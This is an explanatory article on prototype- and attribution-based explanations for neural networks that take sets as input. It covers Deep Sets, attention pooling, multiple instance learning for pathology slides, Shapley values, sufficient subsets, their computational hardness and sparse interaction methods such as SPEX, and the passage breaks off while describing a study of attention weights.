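# Prototype-based explanations for models that take sets as input

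## What is a set-structured input, and how does a neural network read one?

Some machine-learning models take a set-structured input, which is a collection with a variable number of elements whose order carries no information. One model estimates a salary from the skills listed in a job posting, another recognises a person from a batch of photographs, and a third looks for cancer in thousands of small crops of one tissue slide. Prototype-based explanation is one way to make the predictions of such models understandable. The model learns typical examples, called prototypes, and predicts by comparing each new input with them. Someone who wants to know why a posting got a high salary estimate can then look at the prototypes it resembled.

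The job postings are the simplest case. *Enhancing Job Salary Prediction with Disentangled Composition Effect Modeling* (Ji, Sun and Zhu, 2025) uses 212,676 postings for IT jobs, whose skills all come from a list of 1,374. That list is the universe, the collection of all elements that can occur in any input set. Its elements are discrete. A posting either includes "Linux" or it doesn't, and nothing lies halfway between "Linux" and "HTML".

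Photographs have no such list. *Generalized Relevance Learning Grassmann Quantization* (Mohammadi, Babai and Wilkinson, 2024) describes a method for classifying image sets in which several pictures show one subject under different lighting, poses or facial expressions. Each picture becomes a vector, a list of D numbers, so m pictures fill a table with D rows and m columns. The elements are points in a continuous space, where two of them can be close without being identical. *Convolutional Set Transformer* (Chinello and Boracchi, 2025) mentions other sets of this kind, such as several images of one patient for melanoma detection, or pictures of rooms from which a model identifies the hotel.

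Tissue slides also become sets of vectors, though for a more practical reason. A scanned slide can have billions of pixels and, as *PathBench-MIL* (2025) explains, typically doesn't fit into the memory of a graphics processor. *Test-Time Instance Selection for Improved Whole Slide Image Analysis* (2026) describes the usual workaround: cut the slide into N patches, use an image network to turn each patch into a vector, then combine the N vectors into a single vector for the slide. N can reach tens of thousands, and it differs from slide to slide. The software behind *GCE-MIL* (2026) stores each slide as a table with N rows and 1,024 columns and processes the slides one at a time, so it never has to pad them to a common length.

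Patches have a place in the tissue, and *GCE-MIL* keeps their coordinates in a second table. A model that uses only the first table treats the slide as if someone had cut it up and shuffled the pieces. *WSD-MIL* (2025) criticises conventional slide models for missing the larger architecture of the tissue in this way. Skills have no order to begin with, but ignoring the arrangement of patches is a simplification that the modeller chooses.

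### What goes wrong with an ordinary network

A plain feed-forward network has a fixed number of input slots, each with its own weight. Suppose three skills have the codes 1, 2 and 0, and the slots have the weights 3, 1 and 1. The weighted sum is 3·1 + 1·2 + 1·0 = 5. Listing the same skills in reverse order gives 3·0 + 1·2 + 1·1 = 3, so the salary estimate changes even though the posting is the same. The network also has no slot for a fourth skill.

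In *Set Transformer*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) require a model for sets to give the same output when the elements are reordered and to accept sets of any size. Feed-forward networks meet neither requirement. Recurrent networks, which take in elements one after another, can handle any length but are sensitive to order. Jurewicz and Derczynski (2021) point out in *Set-to-Sequence Methods in Machine Learning* that a model that fails either requirement treats its input as a sequence, even when the data are a set.

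The name for the first requirement is permutation invariance. A function f is permutation invariant if

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x_π(1), …, x_π(n))

for every permutation π of the numbers 1 to n. There is a sister property, permutation equivariance, for models that return one output per element: if the inputs change places, the outputs change places in the same way.

The survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (Xie and Tong, 2025) describes three ways to make a network invariant to the order of a set's elements. The first is to sort the elements into a standard order before the network processes them, but this favours functions that suit the chosen order. The second is to train on many shuffled copies of each set. This gives only approximate invariance, and the computation grows quickly with set size, since ten elements already have 3,628,800 possible orders. The third, which most set networks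 use, is to build invariance into the architecture by combining the elements with an operation whose result doesn't depend on their order, such as addition.

### Deep Sets: encode each element, add, then predict

The standard form comes from Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*:

f(X) = ρ( Σ φ(x) ), where the sum runs over all elements x of the set X.

The network φ turns each element into a vector independently of the others. The sum merges these vectors into one vector of fixed length, a step called pooling. A second network, ρ, turns the pooled vector into the prediction.

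Suppose a job posting lists three skills, with the invented values φ(Python) = (1, 0), φ(Algorithms) = (2, 1) and φ(Linux) = (0, 1), and the predicted salary in thousands is ρ(a, b) = 10 + 2a + ab. Adding the skills in the order Python, Algorithms, Linux gives running totals of (1, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 2). The order Linux, Python, Algorithms gives (0, 1), (1, 1) and (3, 2). Either way, ρ receives (3, 2) and returns 10 + 6 + 6 = 22, a predicted salary of 22 thousand.

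An element's effect on the prediction can depend on which other elements are in the set, which is important for explanation. In the same example, the prediction is 10 for both an empty posting and a posting with only Linux, so Linux alone adds nothing. But adding Linux to Python and Algorithms raises the prediction from 19 to 22. This is an interaction, meaning that the combined effect of several elements differs from the sum of their separate effects. Although the pooling step only adds, interactions can occur because ρ is not linear.

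Zaheer and colleagues proved that if the universe is countable (its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), every permutation-invariant function can be written in this form for some φ and ρ. When the universe is finite, φ can give each skill its own place in a vector. For example, it can turn skill number 17 into a vector of 1,374 places with a 1 in place 17 and zeros elsewhere. The sum then records exactly which skills the posting lists, so ρ can compute any function of them.

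No such checklist exists for vectors in a continuous space. For these, Zaheer and colleagues proved the result only for sets of a fixed size and conjectured the rest. According to the summary of this case in *Advances in Set Function Learning*, a function of the same form can approximate any continuous permutation-invariant function as closely as one likes. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) distinguishes functions that have some decomposition into ρ and φ from those for which both parts can be continuous. Ordinary neural networks compute continuous functions, so the stricter condition is the relevant one for them.

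The method worked on continuous data despite the gap in the proof. Zaheer and colleagues classified 3D objects of 40 kinds using only points on their surfaces, with about 90% accuracy at 5,000 points per object and 82% at 100 points. They also trained networks to sum sets of at most ten handwritten digits, with only the total as the label, and then tested them on sets of up to 50. Their network stayed much more accurate on the larger sets than two recurrent networks did. It still made errors, at about the rate one would expect from misread digits. A classifier that misreads one digit in a hundred will misread at least one digit in a set of 50 about 40% of the time.

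### Other kinds of pooling, and attention

Other operations besides addition also ignore order. Tokar and Sanner (2026), in *Improving Set Function Approximation with Quasi-Arithmetic Neural Networks*, compare the common architectures by their pooling. Deep Sets uses the sum, PointNet (a network for 3D points) uses the maximum in each coordinate, and a normalised variant of Deep Sets uses the mean. The choice affects accuracy. When Lee and colleagues trained networks to output the largest number in a set, the average error was 2.13 with mean pooling, 1.90 with sum pooling, and 0.14 with max pooling. Tokar and Sanner propose a mean that the network can reshape during training. They show that it approximates maximum-type functions well, while its error on sum-type functions tends to grow in proportion to the size of the set.

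All of these networks encode each element separately. Lee and colleagues argue that this inevitably loses some information about interactions between elements. In principle nothing need be lost, since the theorem for countable universes guarantees that a suitable φ and ρ exist, but training may not find them. In one of their test problems, networks had to locate the centres of clusters in a set of points. How a point should be treated there depends on where the other points lie, and plain pooling networks under-fitted.

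Lee and colleagues' Set Transformer uses attention to let elements influence one another before pooling. From each element's vector, the network computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. To update an element, it takes the dot product of that element's query with the key of every element in the set, turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1, and uses these to average the values. It then adds this average to a transformed copy of the element's own vector and processes the result further. After one such layer, the vector for "Python" in a posting with "Machine Learning" can differ from the vector for "Python" in a posting with "HTML". Further layers combine these pairwise interactions into interactions among three or more elements. The output is still a set of the same size, and reordering the input reorders the output in the same way, so any order-free pooling afterwards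 makes the whole network permutation invariant. The Set Transformer's pooling step also uses attention, with a learned vector supplying the query and weights that again sum to 1 across the elements. On the largest-number task, the full model had an error of 0.21, close to that of max pooling, although it has no built-in maximum operation. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation for large sets, since ten thousand patches make a hundred million pairs. For such sets, the model compares elements through a small number m of learned intermediate vectors, which reduces the computation from the order of n² to the order of n·m for a set of n elements.

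Whether attention improves predictions depends on the data. Ji and colleagues tested Deep Sets and the Set Transformer on four collections of job postings. The Set Transformer had a slightly lower root-mean-square error on the IT postings (4.245 against 4.271), and Deep Sets had the lower error on the other three collections. Most of the gaps were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. For postings with a modest number of skills, the network that Deep Sets applies after the sum seems able to capture most of what attention would add.

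### One label for a whole bag

A pathologist's diagnosis applies to a whole slide, and few people have time to label its thousands of patches one by one. Multiple instance learning is the branch of machine learning for data labelled this way. The input set is called a bag, its elements are called instances, and only the bag has a label. *PathBench-MIL* describes multiple instance learning as the predominant approach to AI modelling in computational pathology.

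*Domain Adaptation Without the Compute Burden for Efficient Whole Slide Image Analysis* (2026) states the standard assumption that a positive bag contains at least one positive instance and a negative bag contains none. If yₖ is the unknown label of patch k (1 for tumour, 0 for none), the slide's label is Y = max yₖ. This assumption is strong because it means a single tumour patch determines the slide's label. Predicting a salary from a set of skills is different, since no single skill determines the salary.

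Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, distinguish two designs. A network can score each patch and pool the scores, which shows where the tumour might be, but the patch classifier may learn poorly because it never sees a patch label. Or it can pool the patch vectors first and classify the result, which tends to predict the slide label better but yields no patch scores. Their compromise is a weighted average,

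z = Σ aₖhₖ,

where hₖ is the vector of patch k and the weights aₖ are positive and sum to 1. A small network computes a raw score for each patch from that patch's own vector, so other patches affect a weight only through the normalisation. The patches don't exchange information as they do in the Set Transformer. What made the method attractive to pathologists is that one can colour the slide by the weights and see which regions counted most. Ilse and colleagues themselves regard the weights as a proxy for patch scores.

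### Kinds of explanation

Such a coloured slide is a local explanation, which accounts for a single prediction. A global explanation describes what a model relies on across all its inputs. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a trained model. A self-explainable model is designed for its own computation to serve as the explanation. A prototype is a learned typical example that such a model compares with its input to make a prediction.

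Researchers have studied explainability far less for sets than for single images. Chinello and Boracchi call the explainability of set networks "largely unexplored" and present their architecture as the first with demonstrated support for it. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2018 work on attention weights, but they are right about a weakness of the usual pipeline for sets of photographs. An image network first turns each picture into a vector, and then the set network relates the pictures to one another. A heatmap over the pixels explains only the first stage.

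Ji and colleagues attribute the difficulty to three features of sets. First, the number of subsets that might matter grows exponentially with the number of elements. Second, elements work jointly, and one set can mix several meanings. For example, a front-end job at an AI company may also require some machine learning. Third, sets have no fixed size or order, and no grid on which to display an explanation.

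## Why are there too many subsets to check?

The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the set, as Ji and colleagues point out. An explanation of one prediction has to identify the elements that mattered, including groups of elements that act together. A posting with n skills has 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty set and the whole posting, because each skill is either in a subset or out of it. Ten skills have 1,024 subsets and twenty have 1,048,576. For a slide with 10,000 patches, the number of subsets has 3,011 digits.

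The number of different inputs that a model could receive is a separate count. The IT postings draw on a universe of 1,374 skills, and the number of ways to choose five of them is

(1,374 · 1,373 · 1,372 · 1,371 · 1,370) / 120 ≈ 4 × 10¹³.

Each of these 40 trillion possible postings has only 2⁵ = 32 subsets. Explaining a single prediction means checking those 32 subsets, so the 40 trillion postings matter only for a global explanation. A larger universe of skills would allow more postings, but a posting with five skills would still have 32 subsets.

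Permutation invariance only removes the need to check different orderings of the same set. With three skills a, b and c, an order-sensitive model could respond differently to 16 lists: the empty list, three lists of one skill, six of two and six of three. A permutation-invariant model can respond differently to only eight sets. For ten skills, the number drops from 9,864,101 lists to 1,024 subsets. No reordering turns {a, b} into {a, c}, so the model's outputs for these two sets can be unrelated. In the worst case, an invariant model returns one value for a single subset and another value for all the rest. A person who can only run the model may then have to try every subset to find the exception.

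### What deleting an element does

Suppose a model predicts a salary in thousands from the skills a, b and c in a job posting. The salary is 10, plus 1 for each skill listed, plus 6 if the posting lists both a and b. A posting with all three gets 10 + 3 + 6 = 19. Removing b lowers the prediction to 12, while removing c lowers it only to 18. Most methods for explaining a trained model rely on comparisons like these.

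If a model has a fixed number of input slots, removing an element leaves a slot that must be filled. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), for example, replaces a removed word in a sentence with a placeholder. A set model accepts inputs of any size, so one can leave the element out and run the model on the smaller set.

The effect of deleting an element on the others depends on the pooling. Sum pooling only subtracts the deleted element's vector. With attention pooling, the remaining weights change because they must sum to 1. If three patches have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, deleting the first raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25. In a Set Transformer, even the vectors of the remaining elements change, because the deleted element no longer influences them. Comparing the outputs before and after deletion then measures the element's own contribution together with its effect on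 the others. For an empty set, the sum is the zero vector, but the mean is undefined, so someone has to choose a stand-in.

The smaller set may also be unlike anything in the training data. Real postings that list item a may nearly always list item b as well, and hospitals don't produce slides with only three patches. The network still returns a number for such inputs, but a salary model's training doesn't ensure sensible predictions for fragments of postings.

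Averaging over realistic inputs avoids the odd ones. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, study the version of this idea used in SHAP, a popular explanation method. The value of a subset is the model's average output over all inputs that contain it, weighted by how likely they are. This value can differ greatly from the result of deletion. Suppose that every posting with a also lists b, and that half of these postings list c. The average prediction for postings with a is then 18.5, while the model's output for a alone is 11. The average is the prediction to expect after learning that a posting includes a. Deletion gives the network's output for a alone, which is more directly about the model, but it uses an input that the model may never have received.

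### Shapley values and the pair they hide

A Shapley value turns all these comparisons into one score per element. It is the element's average contribution to the output over all orders in which the elements could be added. These orders belong to the calculation, and the model still ignores the order of its input. The usual formula, which Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) give in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, groups together the orders that lead to the same comparison:

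φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain element i, and v(S) is the value of the subset. With deletion, v(S) is the model's output for S.

In the salary example, skill a adds 1 if b isn't there yet and 7 if it is. Skill a comes after b in three of the six orders, so its Shapley value is (3 · 1 + 3 · 7) / 6 = 4. Skill b also gets 4, by symmetry. Skill c always adds 1. The three values sum to 9, which is the difference between the full prediction of 19 and the starting salary of 10.

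A model without any interaction, which starts at 10 and adds 4 for a, 4 for b and 1 for c, also has Shapley values of 4, 4 and 1.

| Skills listed | Salary with the pair bonus | Salary in the additive model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 |
| a | 11 | 14 |
| b | 11 | 14 |
| c | 11 | 11 |
| a, b | 18 | 18 |
| a, c | 12 | 15 |
| b, c | 12 | 15 |
| a, b, c | 19 | 19 |

For an applicant who knows only a, learning b raises the predicted salary by 7 in one of these models and by 4 in the other. The applicant would want to know which model is in use, but can't work this out from the Shapley values.

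Interaction terms can show that an effect belongs to a pair of elements. The term for a pair is the output for both elements, minus the outputs for each alone, plus the output for the empty set. For a and b this gives 18 − 11 − 11 + 10 = 6. For a and c it gives 12 − 11 − 11 + 10 = 0, and the pair b and c also gets 0. The term for all three skills is their output minus all the smaller terms, 19 − (10 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 6) = 0. These terms are known as Möbius coefficients, and the output for any subset is the sum of the coefficients for the sets within it. A Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the elements involved, so a gets its own 1 plus half of the 6. Readers can't tell from the resulting scores that the 6 belonged to a pair.

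The two models in the table disagree only on postings that contain exactly one of a and b. If the training data include no such posting, both models fit the data equally well, and the network's behaviour on {a} or {b, c} depends on arbitrary details of training. The interaction term of 6 still correctly describes the network, but it is weak evidence about the job market.

Shapley values also give the same total weight to every set size, because an element is equally likely to take any position in a random ordering. For a slide with 10,000 patches, a tenth of the weight in each patch's score comes from comparisons with fewer than 1,000 other patches present, and the model may never have been trained on slides that small.

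### The smallest sufficient subset

Another kind of explanation is a part of the input that is enough on its own to produce the prediction. Suppose a salary of at least 18 counts as high. In the model with the pair bonus, no single skill reaches 18, and neither do {a, c} and {b, c}, which both give 12. The subset {a, b} gives 18, so it's the smallest sufficient subset.

The additive model has the same smallest subset at this threshold. Lowering the threshold to 14 makes skill a sufficient on its own in the additive model, but both a and b are still necessary in the model with the bonus. Whether a subset is sufficient therefore depends on the threshold, and a different threshold can reveal other aspects of the model's behaviour.

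One can find a sufficient subset by going through the elements once and deleting each element whose removal leaves the output above the threshold. For a posting with n skills, this takes n runs of the model. In the example, the procedure keeps a and b and deletes c. If adding an element never lowers the output, the resulting subset would stop being sufficient if any of its elements were removed. But a smaller sufficient subset may exist. Suppose a model calls a slide positive if it contains one strongly abnormal patch or three mildly abnormal ones, and a slide contains all four. If the procedure deletes the strong patch first, it ends with the three mild ones, although the strong patch alone is sufficient. Slides can have several sufficient subsets with no patch in common, so the result can depend on which patch the procedure checks first.

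### How hard are the exact calculations?

With only three skills, anyone can fill in the table by hand. Complexity theory describes how the work grows as the problem gets larger. An algorithm takes polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers expect that none exists. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting all solutions of a logical formula, which researchers believe is harder than solving an NP-complete problem.

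Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that exact Shapley values are as hard to compute as the model's average output over all inputs, apart from a polynomial amount of extra work. They assume that the features are independent and take finitely many values, and that the value of a subset is the average described above. The weights in the Shapley formula depend only on the size of a subset, so computing a Shapley value requires only the total contribution for each size. For skill a in the salary example, the contributions sum to 1 for the empty set, 8 for the two sets of one other skill, and 7 for the set of both. The weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 then give 4. To find these totals, the proof changes the probabilities of the features, which makes larger subsets count for more or less in the average output. Each change gives one linear equation in the unknown totals, and enough equations determine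 them all.

Exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees, because the average outputs of these models are easy to compute. Computing them is #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) activations, and even for logistic regression, which only adds up one score per feature and passes the sum through a sigmoid. A set model that adds one score per skill and converts the total into the probability of a high salary has this form. Shapley values for the total, rather than the probability, are easy to compute because the total is additive.

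Independence is a poor assumption for skills, and dropping it makes Shapley values harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that under one of the simplest models of dependent features, deciding whether a Shapley value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard, even for a function that just returns one feature. If the training data are used as the distribution, computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard in general, although computing the average output takes only one pass through the data.

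These theorems concern averages over likely inputs and don't directly show how hard it is to compute Shapley values based on deletion. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) points out that most earlier complexity results concern the averaging variant, and finds that the difficulty depends on the variant, the type of model and the distribution. The variant closest to deletion is the baseline variant, which replaces missing features with fixed values. If a posting is written as a row of 1,374 zeros and ones, deleting a skill replaces a one with a zero.

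For sufficient subsets, the main results are worst-case results from Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They study models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. A sufficient reason, as they define it, fixes some features and requires the same prediction for every possible setting of the others, which is stricter than sufficiency under deletion. In a job posting, the fixed features may include the absence of a skill. Even checking a proposed reason is coNP-complete for networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with zero), because any one of the many settings could change the prediction. For these networks, deciding whether a reason with at most k features exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that researchers believe to be harder than NP. It is harder than checking one reason because it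 requires a search through the candidate reasons and, for each one, through the settings of the remaining features. The same decision problem is NP-complete for decision trees. It takes polynomial time for a perceptron, a weighted sum with a cut-off, because it is enough to check the k features that contribute most.

Under deletion, checking a subset takes a single run of the model, but finding the smallest subset that keeps the prediction can still be hard, even for a permutation-invariant model such as Deep Sets. Suppose that a company has a list of tasks, that either of two skills is enough for each task, and that the model predicts a high salary only if the posting covers every task. The smallest subset that keeps the prediction high is then the smallest set of skills that includes at least one from every pair. Finding it is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Deep Sets can represent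 this model by using a small ReLU network after the sum to check the pairs.

Finding a smallest explanation can be hard even when that explanation is short. Parameterized complexity treats one quantity, such as the size k of the explanation, separately from the size of the input, and looks for an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in k. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding a smallest sufficient reason is W[1]-hard in k even for a single decision tree, so such an algorithm probably doesn't exist. One can still try all sets of k features, but with 1,374 features and k = 5 that means the same 4 × 10¹³ combinations as before. It is much easier to find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be removed, which takes polynomial time for a single tree. For a majority vote of trees, even the smallest reason is feasible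 to find if both the number of trees and their size are small.

Bassan and colleagues find that when trees vote, the number of trees matters more than their size. A vote among many trees is hard to explain exactly even if each tree has constant size, but several kinds of explanation take only polynomial time if there are few trees. With linear models, a vote between just two is already hard to explain. Such a vote amounts to a very small neural network, so even a small network after the pooling step can make exact explanation hard.

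Despite these results, exact answers may still be feasible for one trained model and one input. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) stress that NP-hardness doesn't make every practical instance intractable. They report that solvers for one common type of optimization problem have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware. They also cite exact methods for choosing the best few features in a linear regression with up to 100,000 candidates. But those methods rely on the simple mathematics of linear regression, and the mathematics of a network with attention is much harder to exploit. For a posting with ten skills, hardness isn't a concern, because a small model can be run on all 1,024 subsets to answer every question exactly.

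### When the structure of the model makes it easy

If the output is a constant plus one score per element, each element's Shapley value is its score. Running the model n + 1 times, once on the empty set and once on each of the n elements alone, gives all the scores. Adding elements from the highest score down until the output reaches a threshold gives the smallest subset that reaches it.

Functions of counts are also easy, even when they aren't additive. If the predicted salary depends only on how many skills a posting lists, there are n + 1 possible outputs instead of 2ⁿ, and all skills have the same Shapley value. This also works with several kinds of element. If a posting lists 20 programming languages and 10 office skills, and the model only counts each kind, there are 21 · 11 = 231 cases instead of about a billion subsets. Skills a and b in the salary example are also interchangeable,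 which leaves six cases instead of eight.

PointNet pools by taking the maximum in each coordinate, so deleting a point that supplies no maximum doesn't change the output. Suppose that it turns three points into the vectors (3, 0), (1, 4) and (2, 2). The pooled vector is (3, 4), with the 3 coming from the first point and the 4 from the second. Deleting the third point leaves this vector unchanged, and the output stays exactly the same because the rest of the network depends only on the pooled vector. The points that supply a maximum are called critical points. They can be found by recording which point has the largest value in each coordinate and keeping one point where several tie. If the pooled vector has 1,024 coordinates, at most 1,024 points are enough to reproduce the output, however many points the scan contains.

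The critical points form a sufficient subset, but not always the smallest one, because they preserve the entire pooled vector and the predicted label may depend on only part of it. If the label in the example depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds 2, the point (3, 0) is enough. The shortcut also requires max pooling. With a sum or a mean, every point with a nonzero vector affects the pooled result, and with attention every point has a positive weight.

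### Sampling

When no such structure is available, one can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. In the salary example, the contribution of a in a random order is either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The average has a standard error of 0.3 over 100 orders and 0.1 over 900. This error depends on how much the contributions vary and how many orders are sampled, not on the number of subsets.

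Large inputs still require a lot of computation, because adding n elements one at a time takes n + 1 runs of the model. For a slide with 10,000 patches, adding them in 100 different orders takes about a million runs. Even exact Shapley values would still not reveal the pair.

An input with 100 elements has about 79 million groups of at most five, so estimating the interactions directly means choosing which groups to check. Random sampling is also unlikely to include all of a large group. If a subset includes each element independently with probability one half, it contains both members of a given pair a quarter of the time, but all members of a given group of 20 only about once in a million draws.

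### Searching for a few interactions

SPEX avoids checking every subset by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few elements. Kang and colleagues report that earlier methods for computing interactions could handle about 20 input features, while SPEX handles about 1,000.

SPEX measures interactions with Fourier coefficients. The coefficient of a group T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| f(S),

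where the sum runs over all subsets S of the input. So one adds the outputs for subsets that contain an even number of T's members, subtracts the outputs for those that contain an odd number, and divides by the number of subsets. In the salary example the coefficients are 13 for the empty group, −2 for a, −2 for b, −0.5 for c, 1.5 for the pair {a, b}, and 0 for the other three groups. They contain the same information as the Möbius coefficients, but Kang and colleagues prefer them because small errors in the outputs stay small, whereas the Möbius calculation can amplify them.

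*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for converting Fourier coefficients into other scores. An element's Shapley value is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over all groups T that contain the element and have an odd number of members. For a, this gives −2 · (−2) = 4. The coefficient of the pair {a, b} doesn't appear in the formula because the pair has an even number of members.

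Computing every coefficient from the definition would take 2ⁿ runs. SPEX instead hides combinations of words or image patches chosen so that the coefficients fall into 256 bins, and it measures only the sum of each bin. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient. To find the group that coefficient belongs to, SPEX switches elements between visible and hidden throughout the experiment. Switching an element reverses the coefficient's sign only if the element is in the group. Switching each element in turn would identify the group in n rounds. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, a technique for repairing damaged messages, to choose combinations of elements to switch together. For groups of up to five elements, the number of rounds then grows only with the logarithm of n. SPEX repeats the whole arrangement three times with different bins and combines the results,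 so that coefficients that share a bin in one arrangement can fall into different bins in another.

Kang and colleagues measure the result's faithfulness with R², the share of the variation in the model's output over randomly masked inputs that the recovered terms can predict. In the salary example, the best additive approximation over all eight subsets is 8.5 + 4a + 4b + c, where each letter is 1 if the skill is present and 0 if it's absent. Its R² is 0.79, and adding the pair's term raises this to 1. On film reviews and two collections of reading questions, SPEX predicted the outputs of language models up to 20% better than methods that score each element separately. In one question with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. In a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball,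 the patches showing the dog and the ball interacted positively, while different parts of the dog interacted negatively because they were partly redundant.

This approach needs many model runs, about 20,000 for 100 features and groups of up to five. Butler and colleagues reduce that number roughly tenfold by also assuming that if {a, b, c} has a large interaction, then {a, b} or {a} probably matters too. In 20 samples each from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, they took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one element at a time. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

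ProxySPEX exploits this pattern by running the model on random subsets of the input, training a sum of small decision trees to predict the outputs, and computing the trees' Fourier coefficients, which takes little computation. About 200 coefficients are enough to retain the trees' accuracy. Butler and colleagues tested the method on texts with up to 512 words and on image-caption pairs with 60 to 85 patches and words. It predicted the masked outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear model fitted to the same runs, and took a third to a fifth of the total computing time of SPEX. They also applied it to a true set, with a classifier's training images as the elements and its performance on a test image as the output, and found near-duplicate training images that were redundant with one another.

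Both methods fail when their assumptions don't hold. Kang and colleagues say that SPEX fails if the interactions aren't sparse. ProxySPEX could fail on a salary bonus that applies if a posting lists both a and b or neither. The pair has a large coefficient, but a and b individually have none. Splitting on a alone doesn't improve the predictions, so a decision tree that splits on one skill at a time may never find the pair. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that their trees do poorly on functions without the nested pattern.

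For sets of patches, the choice of test inputs also matters. A random subset of 1,000 elements nearly always contains between 450 and 550 of them, so a high R² on random subsets shows that the recovered terms predict the model's output when about half of the input is missing. It is very little evidence that they predict the output for subsets of five elements, the size used in a short explanation.

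Under the standard assumption of multiple instance learning, a model calls a slide positive if it contains at least one tumour patch. If a slide has 30 tumour patches, every nonempty group of them has a Fourier coefficient of the same tiny size, so there are more than a billion such coefficients and no sparsity. A random half of the slide would lack a tumour patch only about once in a billion samples, so the sampled outputs would almost certainly all be positive. SPEX and ProxySPEX would then have no variation to learn from, even though any one of the 30 tumour patches is a sufficient subset by itself.

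## What do scores for single elements miss?

Most explanations of set models give each element one score. If a slide has 30 tumour patches and any one of them is enough for a positive result, deleting a single patch doesn't change the result, so a score based on single deletions is zero for all 30. Whether one score per element can describe a prediction depends on how the model combines the elements.

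### When one score per element is exact

If the network ρ that follows the sum in Deep Sets is linear, so that ρ(z) = b + w·z, the prediction splits exactly into one part per element:

f(X) = b + Σ w·φ(x).

The score w·φ(x) is the same in every set, and removing the element lowers the output by that amount. In an invented example, the skills Python, Algorithms and Linux have the vectors (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1), and the readout is 10 + 2a + 3b. Their scores are 2, 7 and 3, so the predicted salary is 10 + 12 = 22.

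This no longer holds once a mean replaces the sum. The prediction for all three skills becomes 10 + 12/3 = 14, and without Linux it is 10 + 9/2 = 14.5. Linux adds a positive amount to the average, but deleting it raises the prediction because its score is below the average of the other two.

With attention pooling and a linear readout, element i contributes aᵢ(w·hᵢ), where aᵢ is its attention weight and hᵢ its vector. A patch with a weight of 0.6 contributes nothing if w·hᵢ is zero, while a patch with a weight of 0.1 contributes 2 if w·hᵢ is 20. So even in this easy case, a slide coloured by attention weights doesn't show how much each patch contributes. It also doesn't show whether a patch raises or lowers the output, since the weights are always positive.

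### Joint effects, spare elements and changing meanings

When ρ isn't linear, an element's effect can depend on the rest of the set. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Evers and Ramchurn, 2022) describes three scores that work with any set model. Single is the model's output for a set that contains only the element being scored. One Removed is the drop in output when you remove that element from the full set. Combined is the mean of the two.

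Three small models each take a bag containing the same two elements and return 1 or 0. The first returns 1 only if both elements are present, the second if at least one is, and the third if exactly one is. In each model, the two elements get the same score by symmetry.

| Score of each element | Both required | Either is enough | Exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One Removed | 1 | 0 | −1 |
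| Combined | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best linear fit over all four subsets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last three rows, elements that must occur together get the same scores as elements that can replace each other. These situations are very different for someone checking a diagnosis. In the "exactly one" model, an element raises the output when it is alone and lowers it when the other is present. The two effects cancel, so both elements get a score of 0 even though they alone determine the output.

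Comparing Single and One Removed would distinguish the three models, but this no longer works for larger bags. If a model requires any two of three elements, each element alone gives 0 and removing one from the full bag doesn't change the output, so both scores are 0 for all three elements.

Early and colleagues built a test with this kind of structure from handwritten digits. A bag belongs to class 1 if it contains an 8 but no 9, class 2 if it contains a 9 but no 8, class 3 if it contains both, and class 0 if it contains neither. An 8 is evidence for class 1 in a bag without a 9 and for class 3 in a bag with one. The researchers therefore ask separately which elements of a bag matter and which class each one supports. Under the standard assumption of multiple instance learning, the two answers coincide because every element that matters is a positive one. When a bag contains evidence for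 several classes, the answers differ, and attention weights can only identify which elements matter.

### How well attention weights find the key elements

Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, tested attention on bags for which they knew the right answer. Each bag had 250 elements, which were either random points in four dimensions, images of handwritten digits, or single cells from breast tumours with 27 protein measurements each. A bag is positive in the standard task if it contains any element of a key population, in the AND task if it contains elements of two key populations, and in the XOR task if it contains elements of exactly one of the two.

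To test how well the weights separate key elements from irrelevant ones in positive bags, they measured the probability that a random key element has a higher weight than a random irrelevant one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each task and data type, they took the five model configurations with the best validation accuracy and trained each 100 times with different random seeds.

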